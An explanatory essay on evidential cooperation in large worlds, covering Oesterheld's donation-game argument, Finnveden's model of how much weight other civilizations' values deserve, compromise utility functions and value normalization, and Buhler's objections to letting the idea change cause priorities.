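# What multiverse-wide cooperation implies for cause prioritization and values

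## What evidential cooperation claims and what it assumes

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an idea from decision theory about how people who want to do good on a large scale should treat values they do not share. The universe is probably far bigger than the part anyone on Earth can observe or affect, and it probably contains many other agents, some of whom reason much as some humans do but care about different things. According to ECL, a person who helps other value systems gains evidence that such agents will help hers, and this evidence gives her a reason to help even though she and they can never affect each other. The practical question is whether that reason should change what she works on today. For example, should someone who has spent her career reducing suffering put part of her effort into ends she does not share because distant agents care about them?

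Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduced ECL and still makes the fullest case for it. The paper begins with a game for twenty players.

### The donation game

Oesterheld adapts the game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own payoff. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. They also learn from the letter that the organizer picked them because they think alike about such odd problems.

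A player gets $5 more by sending D, whatever the others do. But if all twenty follow that reasoning, each gets $5, whereas if all twenty send C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A player does best by defecting while everyone else cooperates ($43) and worst by cooperating alone ($0), but people who think alike are unlikely to end up in either situation. A player who works through the letter and chooses C has some evidence that the other 19 will too, since they are working through the same letter in much the same way. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality.

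How strongly must the others' choices follow hers before C pays? Let *p* be the chance that any given player cooperates if she does, and *q* the chance that he cooperates if she defects. Sending C is then worth 38*p* dollars to her on average, and sending D is worth 5 + 38*q*. She should cooperate when

38*p* > 5 + 38*q*, that is, when *p* − *q* > 5/38 ≈ 0.13.

The difference *p* − *q* is a player's evidential influence, meaning how much her taking an action raises the probability that another agent takes the matching action, with no causal link between them. If she thinks each of the others has a 40% chance of cooperating if she defects, she needs to think the chance is above 53% if she cooperates. That means she must expect about two and a half more of the other 19 players to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects. A difference of 13 percentage points is well below what one would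 expect between copies.

Better information can remove this influence. In one of Oesterheld's variants, a postal worker gives a player a very reliable prediction that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She then learns almost nothing more from her own choice, and the argument for C fails unless she had committed to it beforehand. This is a large part of why Oesterheld expects superrationality to matter little between people on Earth. They usually have better evidence about one another than their own decisions provide, but they have no such evidence about agents in regions that cannot be observed.

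In another of Oesterheld's examples, Dennis would like the rule to be that everybody cooperates except him. But his only reason for the exception is self-interest, and every other player has the same reason to exempt herself. His decision to exempt himself is therefore evidence that the others will exempt themselves too.

### From twenty players to a large universe

Oesterheld gives an example of the same structure on a cosmic scale. One agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives somewhere that has little suffering left. With her next piece of effort, she can add 1 unit to what suffering reducers value or 100 units to what other agents value, perhaps by founding a happy society that makes art and does science. Another agent, far away, cares about art and about how interesting things are. Her world already has most of what could interest her, but it also has a good deal of misery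 that she could easily relieve. Both face diminishing returns on their own goals, and each would get more of what she values if both worked on what the other cares about. They can never communicate, but if they reason alike, each one's decision to be generous is evidence that the other will be generous too.

The influence over any single distant agent may be tiny. Oesterheld is willing to suppose that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us on this decision. If a billion agents remain, and one person's cooperation raises each agent's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, that person can expect ten million more cooperators. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024) argue in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that this is not a long-odds gamble. As long as her influences on different agents are roughly independent, she can be nearly certain that she influences a great many of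 them. It would be a long-odds gamble if she thought she probably influenced nobody but had a slight chance of influencing everybody.

When many agents are involved, cooperation also has a drawback that the donation game leaves out. Many of the agents whose choices follow hers share her values, so when she diverts effort to other people's ends, they do too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) models this formally. If the number of agents is large, what a person achieves in her own region is negligible compared with what happens everywhere else. Whether she gains then depends on how much help agents with other values start giving to hers and how much effort agents with her own values withdraw, each weighted by how common she believes those agents to be.

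Oesterheld's figures illustrate this if we assume that the art lover's choice mirrors the suffering reducer's (1 unit for art or 100 for reducing suffering). Among a thousand agents, half of each kind, suffering reduction gains 500 units if everyone pursues their own values and 50,000 if everyone switches. With only five art lovers in the thousand, the suffering reducers would give up 995 units and get back 500. They break even at about ten art lovers per thousand. The threshold of 13 percentage points no longer applies, because a single person's sacrifice now matters little and even a faint influence is enough. The case for cooperating depends instead on how many potential partners there are, how little they must give up to help, and whether her choice is as good evidence about them as it is about people who share her values, which the calculation above assumes.

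### Help without repayment

The two characters can help each other, but the argument does not require this. Oesterheld illustrates this with a circle of six players. Each can either give $5 to the next player or take $2 for herself, so nobody can repay the person who helps her. A player still does better to give if her giving raises the chance that her predecessor gives by more than 40 percentage points. (This threshold is higher than 13 because only one person can benefit her.) Adding players does not change this threshold. Ordinary cooperation relies on rewards and punishments over repeated rounds, which would have to pass through every member of the circle, so one unreliable member could make it fail.

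Cooperation can work even when players are arranged in a line and each can help only the next. The first player can give but has nobody to receive from, much as an advanced civilization might be able to help a primitive one and get nothing back. While the players do not know their positions, each has reason to think that someone before her is making the same choice. Once they know, the first player has no reason to give, the second can foresee this and has no reason to give either, and cooperation breaks down along the line. Players avoid this if they act on the policy they would have committed to before learning their positions.

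Lukas Gloor drew the practical rule in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (2017), a blog post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing suffering. A person should help whichever values she is best placed to help, and expect help from whichever agents are best placed to give it. A suffering reducer who promotes art, for example, need not expect art lovers in particular to help her in return. She has no comparable reason to help agents who would never reason in this way, since leaving them out does not harm any fellow cooperator. She also cannot save effort by only pretending to help, because distant agents will never see what she does, and she should expect those who think like her to be pretending too.

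ECL differs from what decision theorists call acausal trade, in which each party works out or simulates the other's reasoning and makes its help conditional on what it finds. In ECL, a person uses only her own decision as evidence of what others do.

### What has to be true

ECL depends first on a decision theory that counts this kind of evidence. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the option with the highest expected value given that she picks it, so she takes into account what her choice indicates about others. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, and she should defect in the donation game. Oesterheld stays neutral among the several non-causal theories that support cooperation, and acknowledges that causal decision theory has more support among philosophers. Readers who are unsure which theory is right may still have reason to care about ECL.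 Nguyen and Aldred cite the "evidentialist's wager", an argument by William MacAskill and colleagues that even a modest credence that this kind of evidence counts could determine what to do, because far more is at stake if it does. They are uncomfortable with applying the wager to someone who is almost certain of causal decision theory.

The second assumption is that the universe contains enough agents. This could be true if space extends far beyond the observable region, or if there are many worlds, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics hold. If the universe is infinite, total value may be infinite too, which would make actions hard to compare. Gloor, like Nguyen and Aldred, considers this a problem for everyone who judges actions by their total consequences, not one specific to ECL.

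Next, the person must have universe-wide values. Lukas Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, defines these as values for which distant effects, if large enough, would dominate a decision. Someone who cares only about her family, or only about Earth, gains nothing when a remote civilization does more to promote her ideals. Most people probably have a mixture of values, and Finnveden suggests that for them ECL applies to the universe-wide part.

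Finally, some of the agents whose decisions follow hers must have different values. If they all shared her values, they would be working for those values already, and there would be nothing to trade. Oesterheld expects differences because a decision theory concerns how to reach goals, whatever they are. He points to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter but disagree widely about ethics. This assumption is the most contested of the four. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't.

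A cooperator also needs some idea of what her partners want and some way to provide it. Since we don't know what aliens value, Gloor suggests starting with the values found on Earth, because our world probably resembles at least some others. On that reading, the argument leads to the fairly ordinary conduct of cooperating more than usual with the value systems that people here already hold.

### The compromise utility function

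How far should the helping go? Suppose that two agents each face a choice between a benefit of size *x* to their own values and a slightly larger benefit, *x* + ε, to the other's. If both lean toward their own side, both will turn down the exchange when ε is small, and both end up worse off than they could have been. From cases like this Oesterheld concludes that in an ideal compromise nobody leans at all. Every participant would maximize the same function, a weighted sum of everyone's values:

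*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where each *u* stands for one participant's values and each λ for the weight those values receive. This is the compromise utility function. Treutlein proves the central point, that participants must all maximize the same weighted sum if they are to exhaust the gains from trade (the improvement each party gets, by its own values, when all take one another's values into account). He rejects Oesterheld's way of arriving at the weights, because it can leave some participants worse off than if they had never cooperated.

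The function changes what counts as selfish. Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Universes can specialize*, likens producing what one happens to prefer to defecting. Following the function also requires much less coordination than one might expect. If value adds up across regions, as it does for a utilitarian who counts total happiness, each agent can maximize the sum in its own region without knowing what the others are doing. This fails for someone who cares about average happiness across the universe, because the value of one more happy life then depends on how happy everyone else is. No human could compute such a sum anyway, but people can hope to follow a cooperation heuristic, a simple rule that comes close enough to the ideal compromise. Oesterheld's first suggestion is to help other agents achieve their goals whenever they gain much more than one's own values lose.

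### How the debate developed

Oesterheld's August 2017 paper used an older name for the idea, multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). He recommended promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. Above all, he recommended ensuring that humanity's descendants cooperate in this way, since they will be better at working out what distant agents want. Gloor's essay of the same year explained the idea in plainer language. It also argued that if the reasoning is sound, a person who ignores it gets evidence about her counterparts from that choice too, so carrying on as before is not automatically safe.

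The newer name was in common use by 2023, when Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, listed every implication he knew of that seemed plausible and important enough to affect decisions. He called the subject speculative and judged several of the effects to be small. His list shifted attention from whether the argument works to how much it would change any particular priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk hosted much of the early work, but its interest has since declined, and its *Overview* of the literature notes that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities. Oesterheld and Nguyen have meanwhile teamed up with Emery Cooper to study and improve how AI systems reason about decision theory, a project described in Manifund's *Acausal safety*.

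## How much weight other agents' values receive

In the ideal compromise, nobody favors her own values. Oesterheld's argument for this ideal mostly assumes that the participants' choices are perfectly correlated. If a person's choice is weaker evidence about the choices of agents with other values than about the choices of agents who share hers, she has less reason to help values she does not share. *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden's companion to his 2023 list of implications, uses a small model to estimate how much reason remains. Finnveden built the model to estimate the value of work on how AI systems treat distant civilizations, but it applies to any choice between one's own values and a broad range of others.

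### Finnveden's model

Suppose we can either benefit our own universe-wide values by *x* units or benefit the values of a random distant civilization by 1 unit. How large does *x* have to be before we should benefit our own values?

Two numbers describe each civilization *i*. Its value overlap with us, *v*(*i*), is how much we care about a benefit to its values, as a fraction of how much we care about an equal benefit to our own. It is 1 if the civilization shares our values and 0 if we are indifferent to what it wants. Our evidential influence on it, *c*(*i*), is the probability that its choice follows ours rather than being made independently. This is *p* − *q* in the donation game. Let *f* be the average of *v*(*i*) over all *N* civilizations, where *N* is very large.

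If we ignore ECL, we care about a random civilization only to the extent that its values overlap with ours, so a unit of benefit to it is worth *f* to us. We should then help ourselves if *x* > *f*.

With ECL, we also have to consider what our choice indicates about everyone else. Finnveden assumes that other civilizations face the matching choice, between *x* units for their own values and 1 unit for a random civilization. If we help ourselves, civilization *i* becomes more likely, by *c*(*i*), to help itself, which is worth *x* · *v*(*i*) to us. If we help a random civilization, it becomes more likely, by the same amount, to do likewise, which is worth *f* to us. Adding up over all civilizations, we should help ourselves only if *x* · Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) > *f* · Σ*c*(*i*), that is, if

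*x* > *f* · Σ*c*(*i*) / Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*).

Our own civilization belongs in both sums, with *c* and *v* equal to 1, but it makes almost no difference when *N* is large. The right-hand side is the weight that a benefit to a random civilization should get under ECL, compared with an equal benefit to our own values. Without ECL, that weight is *f*, so the fraction after *f* is the multiplier that ECL puts on helping others. No overlap exceeds 1 in the model, so the multiplier is never below 1.

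To estimate it, Finnveden separates our influence on those who share our values from our influence on those who don't. Let *a* be our average influence weighted by overlap, and *b* our average influence weighted by lack of overlap:

*a* = Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) / Σ*v*(*i*), and *b* = Σ*c*(*i*)(1 − *v*(*i*)) / Σ(1 − *v*(*i*)).

The overlaps add up to *Nf* and the lacks of overlap to *N*(1 − *f*). So Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) equals *aNf*, and Σ*c*(*i*) equals *aNf* + *bN*(1 − *f*). Dividing the second by the first gives

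multiplier = 1 + (*b*/*a*) · (1 − *f*)/*f*,

and multiplying this by *f* gives

weight = *f* + (1 − *f*) · *b*/*a*.

In the second formula, a fraction *f* of any benefit to a random civilization goes, on average, to things we value, and that part counts in full. The rest counts at the rate *b*/*a*, because our choice is *b*/*a* times as much evidence about agents with other values as about agents with ours. If all our influences were a thousand times weaker, neither formula would change, as long as there were still enough civilizations for their combined response to far exceed what we do ourselves.

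### What the numbers come to

To estimate *f*, Finnveden gives a one-third chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism (the view that only pleasure and suffering matter). In that case, he guesses that a third of evolved civilizations' universe-wide values would aim at the same thing. Otherwise, he expects to hold complex values that depend on accidents of human evolution, and to care about benefits to other civilizations 10% as much as benefits to his own. This gives *f* = ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10%, or about 18%. He says he is close to clueless about *b*/*a* and picks one third. The multiplier is then 1 + ⅓ × 0.82/0.18, or about 2.5, which raises the weight on a random civilization's values from 0.18 to 0.45.

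An example with 100 civilizations shows where this comes from. Suppose 18 of them share our values completely and 82 not at all, and our influence is 3% on each of the 18 and 1% on each of the 82. If we help ourselves, we can expect 0.54 more of the 18 to help themselves, which is worth 0.54*x* to us, and 0.82 more of the 82 to do the same, which is worth nothing to us. If we help a random civilization instead, we can expect 1.36 more civilizations to do so. Each has an 18% chance of picking one that shares our values, so this is worth about 0.245 to us. The two options are equally good when *x* is 0.245/0.54, or about 0.45.

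The multiplier varies a great deal with both inputs:

| Average overlap *f* | *b*/*a* = 0 | *b*/*a* = 0.1 | *b*/*a* = 1/3 | *b*/*a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 20 |
| 18% | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |

If our choices are no evidence about agents with other values, *b*/*a* is 0 and ECL changes nothing. If they are equally strong evidence about everyone, *b*/*a* is 1, the multiplier is 1/*f*, and a random civilization's values count as much as our own. The multiplier can increase least for people who already care a lot about strangers' values. At an overlap of 50%, ECL can at most double the weight they give those values. A person who starts at 5% could end up caring many times more, but at any *b*/*a* below 1 she would still give strangers less weight than the person who started at 50%.

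Finnveden's overall guess is that ECL makes this kind of help 1.5 to 10 times as important as it would otherwise be. He calls the numbers in his example "terrible" and tells readers not to take them too seriously. A high *b*/*a* alone is not enough to reach the top of the range, because with an overlap of 18% the multiplier cannot exceed 5.6 unless our choices are better evidence about agents with *other* values than about those with ours. In *Implications of ECL*, the version of his list on his own blog, Finnveden also writes that he would be surprised if random alien values deserved more than half the weight of our own. If so, a tenfold increase is possible only for someone who starts with an overlap of 5% or less. The bottom of the range is easier to reach. In the same post he guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people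 who share his, and a *b*/*a* of 0.1 gives a multiplier of about 1.5 in his example.

Averaging over his moral uncertainty also affects the result, and he grants that this is not obviously the right way to handle it. With *b*/*a* still at one third, treating simple and complex values separately would give multipliers of about 1.7 and 4, respectively. He also assumes that other civilizations face matching choices, which he calls a bit shaky. This requires that they value our help about as much as we would value theirs, and that our opportunity to help is not unusually good or bad.

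### Who counts as a participant

Civilizations that care only about their own region have no reason to cooperate with distant agents, so our decision to cooperate is no evidence of what they will do, and *c*(*i*) is 0 for them. They add nothing to either sum in the multiplier, so it doesn't depend on how common they are. Finnveden leaves out distant misaligned AIs (AIs whose values differ greatly from those their makers intended) on the same grounds. He doubts that including them would more than double the value of this kind of help, since he expects them to be about as numerous as evolved civilizations and thinks the case for cooperating with them is weaker.

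Agents who don't participate still affect the weight because they can receive help. Suppose that our choices are equally good evidence about all participants, so each participant's values deserve the same weight as ours. If half of the civilizations that a project benefits don't participate and share none of our values, the weight on a random beneficiary falls from 1 to 0.5. Half of our help goes to agents whose gain we don't care about, and so does half of the help from participants elsewhere who do the same.

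Cooperators therefore benefit from directing help toward participants where possible. Oesterheld thinks that non-participants are the only agents a cooperator can safely exclude. Any narrower rule that happens to favor her fails for the same reason as Dennis's exemption of himself. Oesterheld requires a participant to have universe-wide values that others can identify and serve, and to care about states of the world, not only about her own conduct or state of mind. Everyone must also be better off if all cooperate.

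In one of Oesterheld's examples, the Namuhs are a thoughtful species who reason about decision theory much as we do but care only about Namuhs. Their bodies need laws of physics different from ours, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs, so we can do nothing for them. In another, a civilization of mathematicians wants new and interesting theorems. We could produce some, but they are so much better at it that they have probably found ours already.

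Only 23.6% of the philosophers in a survey Oesterheld cites called themselves consequentialists, but he thinks far more people than that meet the requirement to care about states of the world, because people who live by rules usually care about outcomes too. Someone who refuses to lie may also want there to be less lying in the world, and distant agents can help with that. Indifference to distant places is probably a bigger obstacle. A commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, guessed that much of the skepticism about it comes from people who don't care much about distant events. The reply conceded that ECL would affect such people's actions less.

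### Putting different values on one scale

Finnveden compares *x* units for one set of values with 1 unit for another, which requires a common unit. If we care about others only because their values overlap with ours, we can measure every benefit by how much we care about it. Once we help values we don't share, we need another way to decide when a benefit to them is as large as a benefit to ours. Preferences alone can't determine this, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change its preferences or choices, but makes those utilities count a hundred times as much in a sum of everyone's utilities. Choosing a scale for each value system therefore amounts to choosing its weight in the compromise.

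One common approach scores each agent's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. Oesterheld objects that this can heavily favor some agents. For example, one agent might care almost entirely about an outcome that is hardly ever attainable, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad and can usually make a good one more likely. Nearly every decision would then favor the second agent, and the first would get so little that he may have no reason to take part.

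Variance normalization instead adjusts each value system's scale so that its scores vary equally widely across the possible outcomes. It does this by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the first agent is satisfied in 1% of possible outcomes and the second in half of them. Their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so one of the first agent's rare successes counts about five times as much as one of the second's. Values that are hard to benefit thus get extra weight when there is a chance to benefit them. Oesterheld suggests this as an informal rule because agents with such values would otherwise have little incentive to cooperate. Treutlein reports a formal argument for the method by William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who showed in 2020 that, assuming we know very little about what people will want, it gives all voters an equal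 chance of changing which option wins.

Oesterheld shows the effect with a cake machine. Two agents can each either send themselves some cake or send the other 20% more. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, agent 2 has the reverse taste, and the machine turns out to make only vanilla. If they simply add up their utilities, counting 2 points for a preferred cake and 1 for the other kind, all the cake should go to agent 2 and agent 1 gets nothing. Variance normalization doubles agent 1's weight, because she gets half as much out of each vanilla cake. With these weights, each should send cake to the other, and both end up with 1.2 cakes instead of 1.

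But before they knew the flavor, both could have accepted equal weights as a fair gamble, and Oesterheld argues that they should keep those weights after learning it. He doubts that such discoveries will change the weights much in practice, since we are unlikely to learn enough about the rest of the universe to know which values are hard to benefit overall.

Treutlein objects to such weights with an example in which player 1 can give up 1 unit to provide player 2 with 3. Player 2's best action for herself is already the best she can do for player 1, so she has nothing to offer in return. Because both players' utilities have the same variance, maximizing the normalized sum requires player 1 to make the sacrifice without gaining anything. Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's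 gains over what they would get without cooperation.

The Nash solution can go wrong too. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 units each if they don't cooperate. Players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by working together. The Nash solution gives them only 4.33 each and gives 5.67 to player 3, who can do very little for them, so they would do better to leave her out.

Nobody has settled how to set the weights. Oesterheld suggests that a value system should gain in proportion to the resources its holders contribute, since people with very common values would otherwise have little reason to join. If we have only a vague idea of what some agents want, their values will seldom change our decisions, however much weight they get.

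### How large the gains are

Giving other values a high weight does not guarantee that anyone gains much. Oesterheld illustrates this with *n* agents whose choices match perfectly and who are indifferent to one another's goals. Each can produce either a benefit *s* for her own values or a benefit *t* for each of *k* randomly chosen agents. If all of them help others, each expects to get *kt* instead of *s*. Helping is therefore better whenever *kt* > *s*, and her own values get no priority. But with *k* = 1, she gets ten times as much if *t* is ten times *s*, and only 1% more if *t* is 1% larger than *s*.

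When influence is weaker, the help has to be worth more, as in the circle of six players. Suppose two agents each think the other is 80% likely to make the same choice as she does, whether that is to help or not to help. Each should then help only if the benefit to the other is at least 1/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 1.7, times what she gives up.

Agents sometimes have nothing to gain from cooperating. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel one ruler uses for the other's goal is an equal loss to their own. If production gets more efficient as they make more of one product, making both is worse than specializing. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, since most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible.

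Diminishing returns are a more promising source of gains. An agent who has so far worked only for her own values can usually divert a little effort with almost no loss to them, and that effort may do a lot for someone else's values. Treutlein models this with two equally well-off kinds of agent, each of which can divide its resources between its own values and the other kind's. He compares the case where value grows with the square root of resources to the case where it grows with their logarithm, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount.

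The results depend on the probability an agent assigns to any given other agent being of the other kind. The table below applies Treutlein's formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case. The gains are relative to what an agent gets if everyone pursues only their own values.

| Chance that another agent has the other values | Square root: resources given away | Square root: gain | Logarithm: resources given away | Logarithm: gain |
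|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

In the square-root case, the gains shrink roughly with the square of this chance, an effect Stuart Armstrong called a "double decrease" in earlier work on acausal trade. When each kind thinks the other is rarer, it expects help from fewer agents and less help from each. In the logarithmic case, the gains fall much more slowly, because an agent who gives away a quarter of a billion units loses very little by her own values, while the first units spent on the other kind's values do a great deal of good.

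Treutlein also uses the same probability to account for doubts about whether the other agents' decisions follow ours. If two value systems are equally common but our choices provide a third as much evidence about agents with the other system as about agents with ours, we can treat the probability as 25%. Finnveden's guess for *b*/*a* then corresponds to the middle row, where cooperation improves outcomes by 5% in one case and 30% in the other.

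These figures assume that all agents start from the same prior beliefs about who exists. Treutlein warns that if they do not, the gains could be smaller or the analysis could fail altogether. He is also unsure what happens if there are about as many value systems as agents. Each agent could then expect so few others to hold any particular set of values, including her own, that what she achieves in her own region would no longer be negligible.

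## Whether a choice is evidence about people with different values

ECL gives a person a reason to help other value systems only if her choice is evidence about what agents with those values choose. If a suffering reducer's choices are evidence only about other suffering reducers, she does better to keep reducing suffering, and every practical recommendation people have drawn from ECL no longer applies.

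The better the exchange, the less evidence she needs. In Oesterheld's example, the suffering reducer and the art lover can each produce 1 unit for their own values or 100 for the other's. Suppose there are equally many of each, and her choice provides 10% as much evidence about an art lover as about a fellow suffering reducer. (This is the ratio *b*/*a* in Finnveden's model.) Then for every ten suffering reducers who switch along with her, one art lover does too, so her values lose 10 units and gain 100. She would break even at a ratio of 1%.

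Few real opportunities are likely to be so lopsided. If others gained only three units for each one she gave up, the ratio would have to be above a third. A larger universe would not lower this threshold, because it multiplies losses and gains equally.

### The case for broad evidence

The case for a high ratio starts from Oesterheld's claim that values and rationality vary independently, because a decision theory can serve any goal. Gloor explicitly assumes this independence. He expects some agents with other values to reason about decisions as we do, if an agent's values don't strongly affect how it decides.

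Even if this is right, the ratio could be low. Two agents with the same decision theory may still disagree about whether the universe is large, whether their choices are evidence about each other, or what cooperating would involve.

Finnveden applies a more direct argument to two groups of people on Earth. In our situation, upside-focused people should, by their own values, mainly try to create good futures, and downside-focused people should mainly try to prevent bad ones, typically futures with a lot of suffering. When an upside-focused person helps downside-focused values, she gets some evidence that distant upside-focused people will do the same, which is worse by her values, and some evidence that distant downside-focused people will help upside-focused values, which is better. Finnveden points out that the argument for helping the other side is almost the same whichever side one is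 on. If her values play no part in the reasoning, her decision should be equally good evidence about both groups. Each side should then be about as willing to help the other's values as its own.

He adds that people of both kinds have thought about ECL in similar ways. Actual cases like this are rare in the debate, so they have some value as evidence. They support the view that people with similar backgrounds can reason alike and still want different things. But because these people belong to the same species and often to the same intellectual circles, their example is much weaker evidence about agents whose backgrounds are nothing like ours.

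Finnveden also gives a counter-argument. A person learns most of what she knows about how readily people accept ECL by watching what others decide. Her own decision may add little to that, just as a player who has the postal worker's forecast learns little from her own choice in the donation game. Her decision may mostly be evidence about agents who are especially similar to her and in especially similar situations, and sharing her values may be an important part of that similarity.

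He is quite uncertain. His decisions seem to him somewhat, but not hugely, weaker evidence about people with other values than about people who share his. He reaches his estimate of at least 10% by averaging over his uncertainty and has no detailed derivation for it. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the ratio is 1 and a 90% chance that it is zero would also arrive at 10%, if her influence on people who share her values were the same in both cases.

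At a ratio of 10%, an upside-focused person who otherwise cared nothing for downside-focused values should make a sacrifice for those values only if they gain more than ten times what she gives up. Whether that makes ECL important depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein's formulas for two equally common kinds of agent can be used to estimate the value of cooperating at this ratio. If value grows with the square root of resources, cooperating is worth about as much to each kind as 1% more resources. If value grows with their logarithm, and each agent starts with a billion units, it is worth nearly as much as six times the resources.

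Oesterheld's estimate falls between these two results. Nguyen and Aldred's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports that he considers acting on ECL about as good for his values as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in his resources and those of the agents who share his values and whose choices follow his. A fairly low ratio is therefore compatible with large gains, but only if a little effort helps the other side a great deal.

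### What has to match before two choices go together

Jim Buhler is much more skeptical. In *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), he asks when one player's choice is evidence about the other's in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He calls players whose choices are evidence about each other's "decision-entangled". In his view, such players need compatible decision theories and compatible evidence. They must also process information similarly enough to form the same beliefs from the same inputs, including beliefs about whether they are entangled. Buhler grants that very different agents could easily arrive at the same decision theory in outline, but he doubts that they would agree on how to apply it in detail.

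In the accompanying *Appendix*, he works out how confident a player must be that the two players are entangled before she should cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating lowers Alice's payoff by 1 whatever Bob does, and Bob's cooperation raises it by 3. She should cooperate if she thinks the chance that they are entangled is above 1/3, the ratio of that loss to that gain. If a lone defector gets 5 instead, cooperating lowers Alice's payoff by 2 when Bob cooperates and by 1 when he defects. The threshold then lies between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on how likely Bob is to cooperate if they are not entangled.

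Buhler treats entanglement as all or nothing, but he notes that being unsure whether two agents are entangled is mathematically equivalent to believing they are partially entangled. The probability Alice assigns to being entangled with Bob therefore equals her evidential influence on him.

A one-in-three chance is a high threshold for a stranger on another planet to meet. Buhler models ECL as a separate prisoner's dilemma with every other agent in the universe, so each potential partner would have to pass a test like this. But when a great many agents may follow a single sacrifice, even a faint influence on each can be enough. The test then applies to the ratio of a person's influence on agents with other values to her influence on agents who share hers.

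### Buhler's case against changing priorities

Buhler later argued that ECL should not change which causes people work on. He wrote the argument in 2023 and published it in 2025, with the warning that he had put his views more strongly than he held them and that they might since have changed. He accepts that in theory everyone should cooperate in this way. But for ECL to make a real difference to someone's priorities, he thinks three things must be true:

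- A non-trivial number of her counterparts, meaning the agents her choice is evidence about, have values that differ from hers.
- She can find out what those values are and how common they are among her counterparts, at least well enough to derive some useful cooperation heuristics.
- She knows of actions that serve the resulting compromise better than working for her own values would.

He says he has not thought carefully enough about whether such counterparts exist to assume they do, and has not thought at all about whether suitable actions are available. He suspects that a person's counterparts either roughly share her values or have values that are very hard to predict. His main objection is that she cannot learn what they want.

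Without that knowledge, he thinks, she should presume that she best serves the compromise by doing what she would have done anyway, because there are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote the right thing. If she guesses wrong, she gives up progress on her own goals and gets nothing in return.

If her counterparts were a fair sample of everyone who practices ECL, that would be a reason to abandon this presumption. Buhler agrees that Oesterheld gives some clues about what that wider group values, but he denies that her counterparts are a fair sample of it. He thinks that when two agents' choices are correlated, it is usually because the agents share an origin, such as the same genes, experiences or design, and that this origin also shapes their values. He asks whether Alice after lunch is more likely to be entangled with Alice before lunch or with a random ECL practitioner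 who shares no origin with her, and he expects readers to choose the earlier Alice with great confidence. He compares this to finding two animals that look and behave exactly alike. They probably have a common ancestor, since unrelated species seldom evolve to be so similar.

The lunch example makes it hard to believe that values and correlation are entirely independent, but it doesn't show how strongly they are connected. Alice before lunch is about as similar to Alice after lunch as anyone could be, but near-copies may be a small fraction of the agents she influences. Whether they are depends on how quickly her influence declines as agents become less like her, compared with how quickly their numbers grow. Shared origins also don't guarantee shared values. Upside- and downside-focused people share much of their background but disagree about which futures matter most. So even if Alice only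 influences agents with histories much like ours, some of them may hold values that she rejects.

Buhler also argues that entanglement is fragile. Alice might draw different conclusions from the same fact depending on her mood or who told her, so even two versions of her on different days might not be entangled. He says that on an ambitious day he would reason through a prisoner's dilemma, but on a less ambitious one he would consider entanglement too unlikely to be worth the effort and defect.

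This is a good reason to expect weak influence in general, but not obviously a reason to expect a low ratio. If moods and accidents disrupt Alice's influence on people with other values, they also disrupt her influence on people who share hers. They would lower the ratio only if they disrupted the first kind of influence more than the second.

### Whether anyone can know what counterparts want

Buhler also rejects the idea that, even if most of Alice's counterparts share her values, the rest are a fair sample of everyone else who practices ECL. Only a few specific ways of reaching a decision would make someone's choices correlate with Alice's, and he would be surprised if people with different values were equally likely to use them. He concedes that this is an intuition, and he knows of no way to estimate what share of her counterparts have other values.

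Nguyen and Aldred are more hopeful. They accept that we may be able to cooperate with only a narrow set of agents, but think this set's values might still be roughly representative of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all evolved civilizations and their digital descendants. They offer this as a possibility without arguing that it is likely, so the inference from what civilizations in general want to what our counterparts want remains undefended.

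Alice could instead try to work out how agents come to be entangled with her and what they would value as a result. Buhler considers this hopeless because small accidents make so much difference that she would need extremely detailed simulations. She would learn only about her own counterparts from these, not anyone else's, and the effort would take resources away from her original goal. He also doubts that she could find easy opportunities without such simulations.

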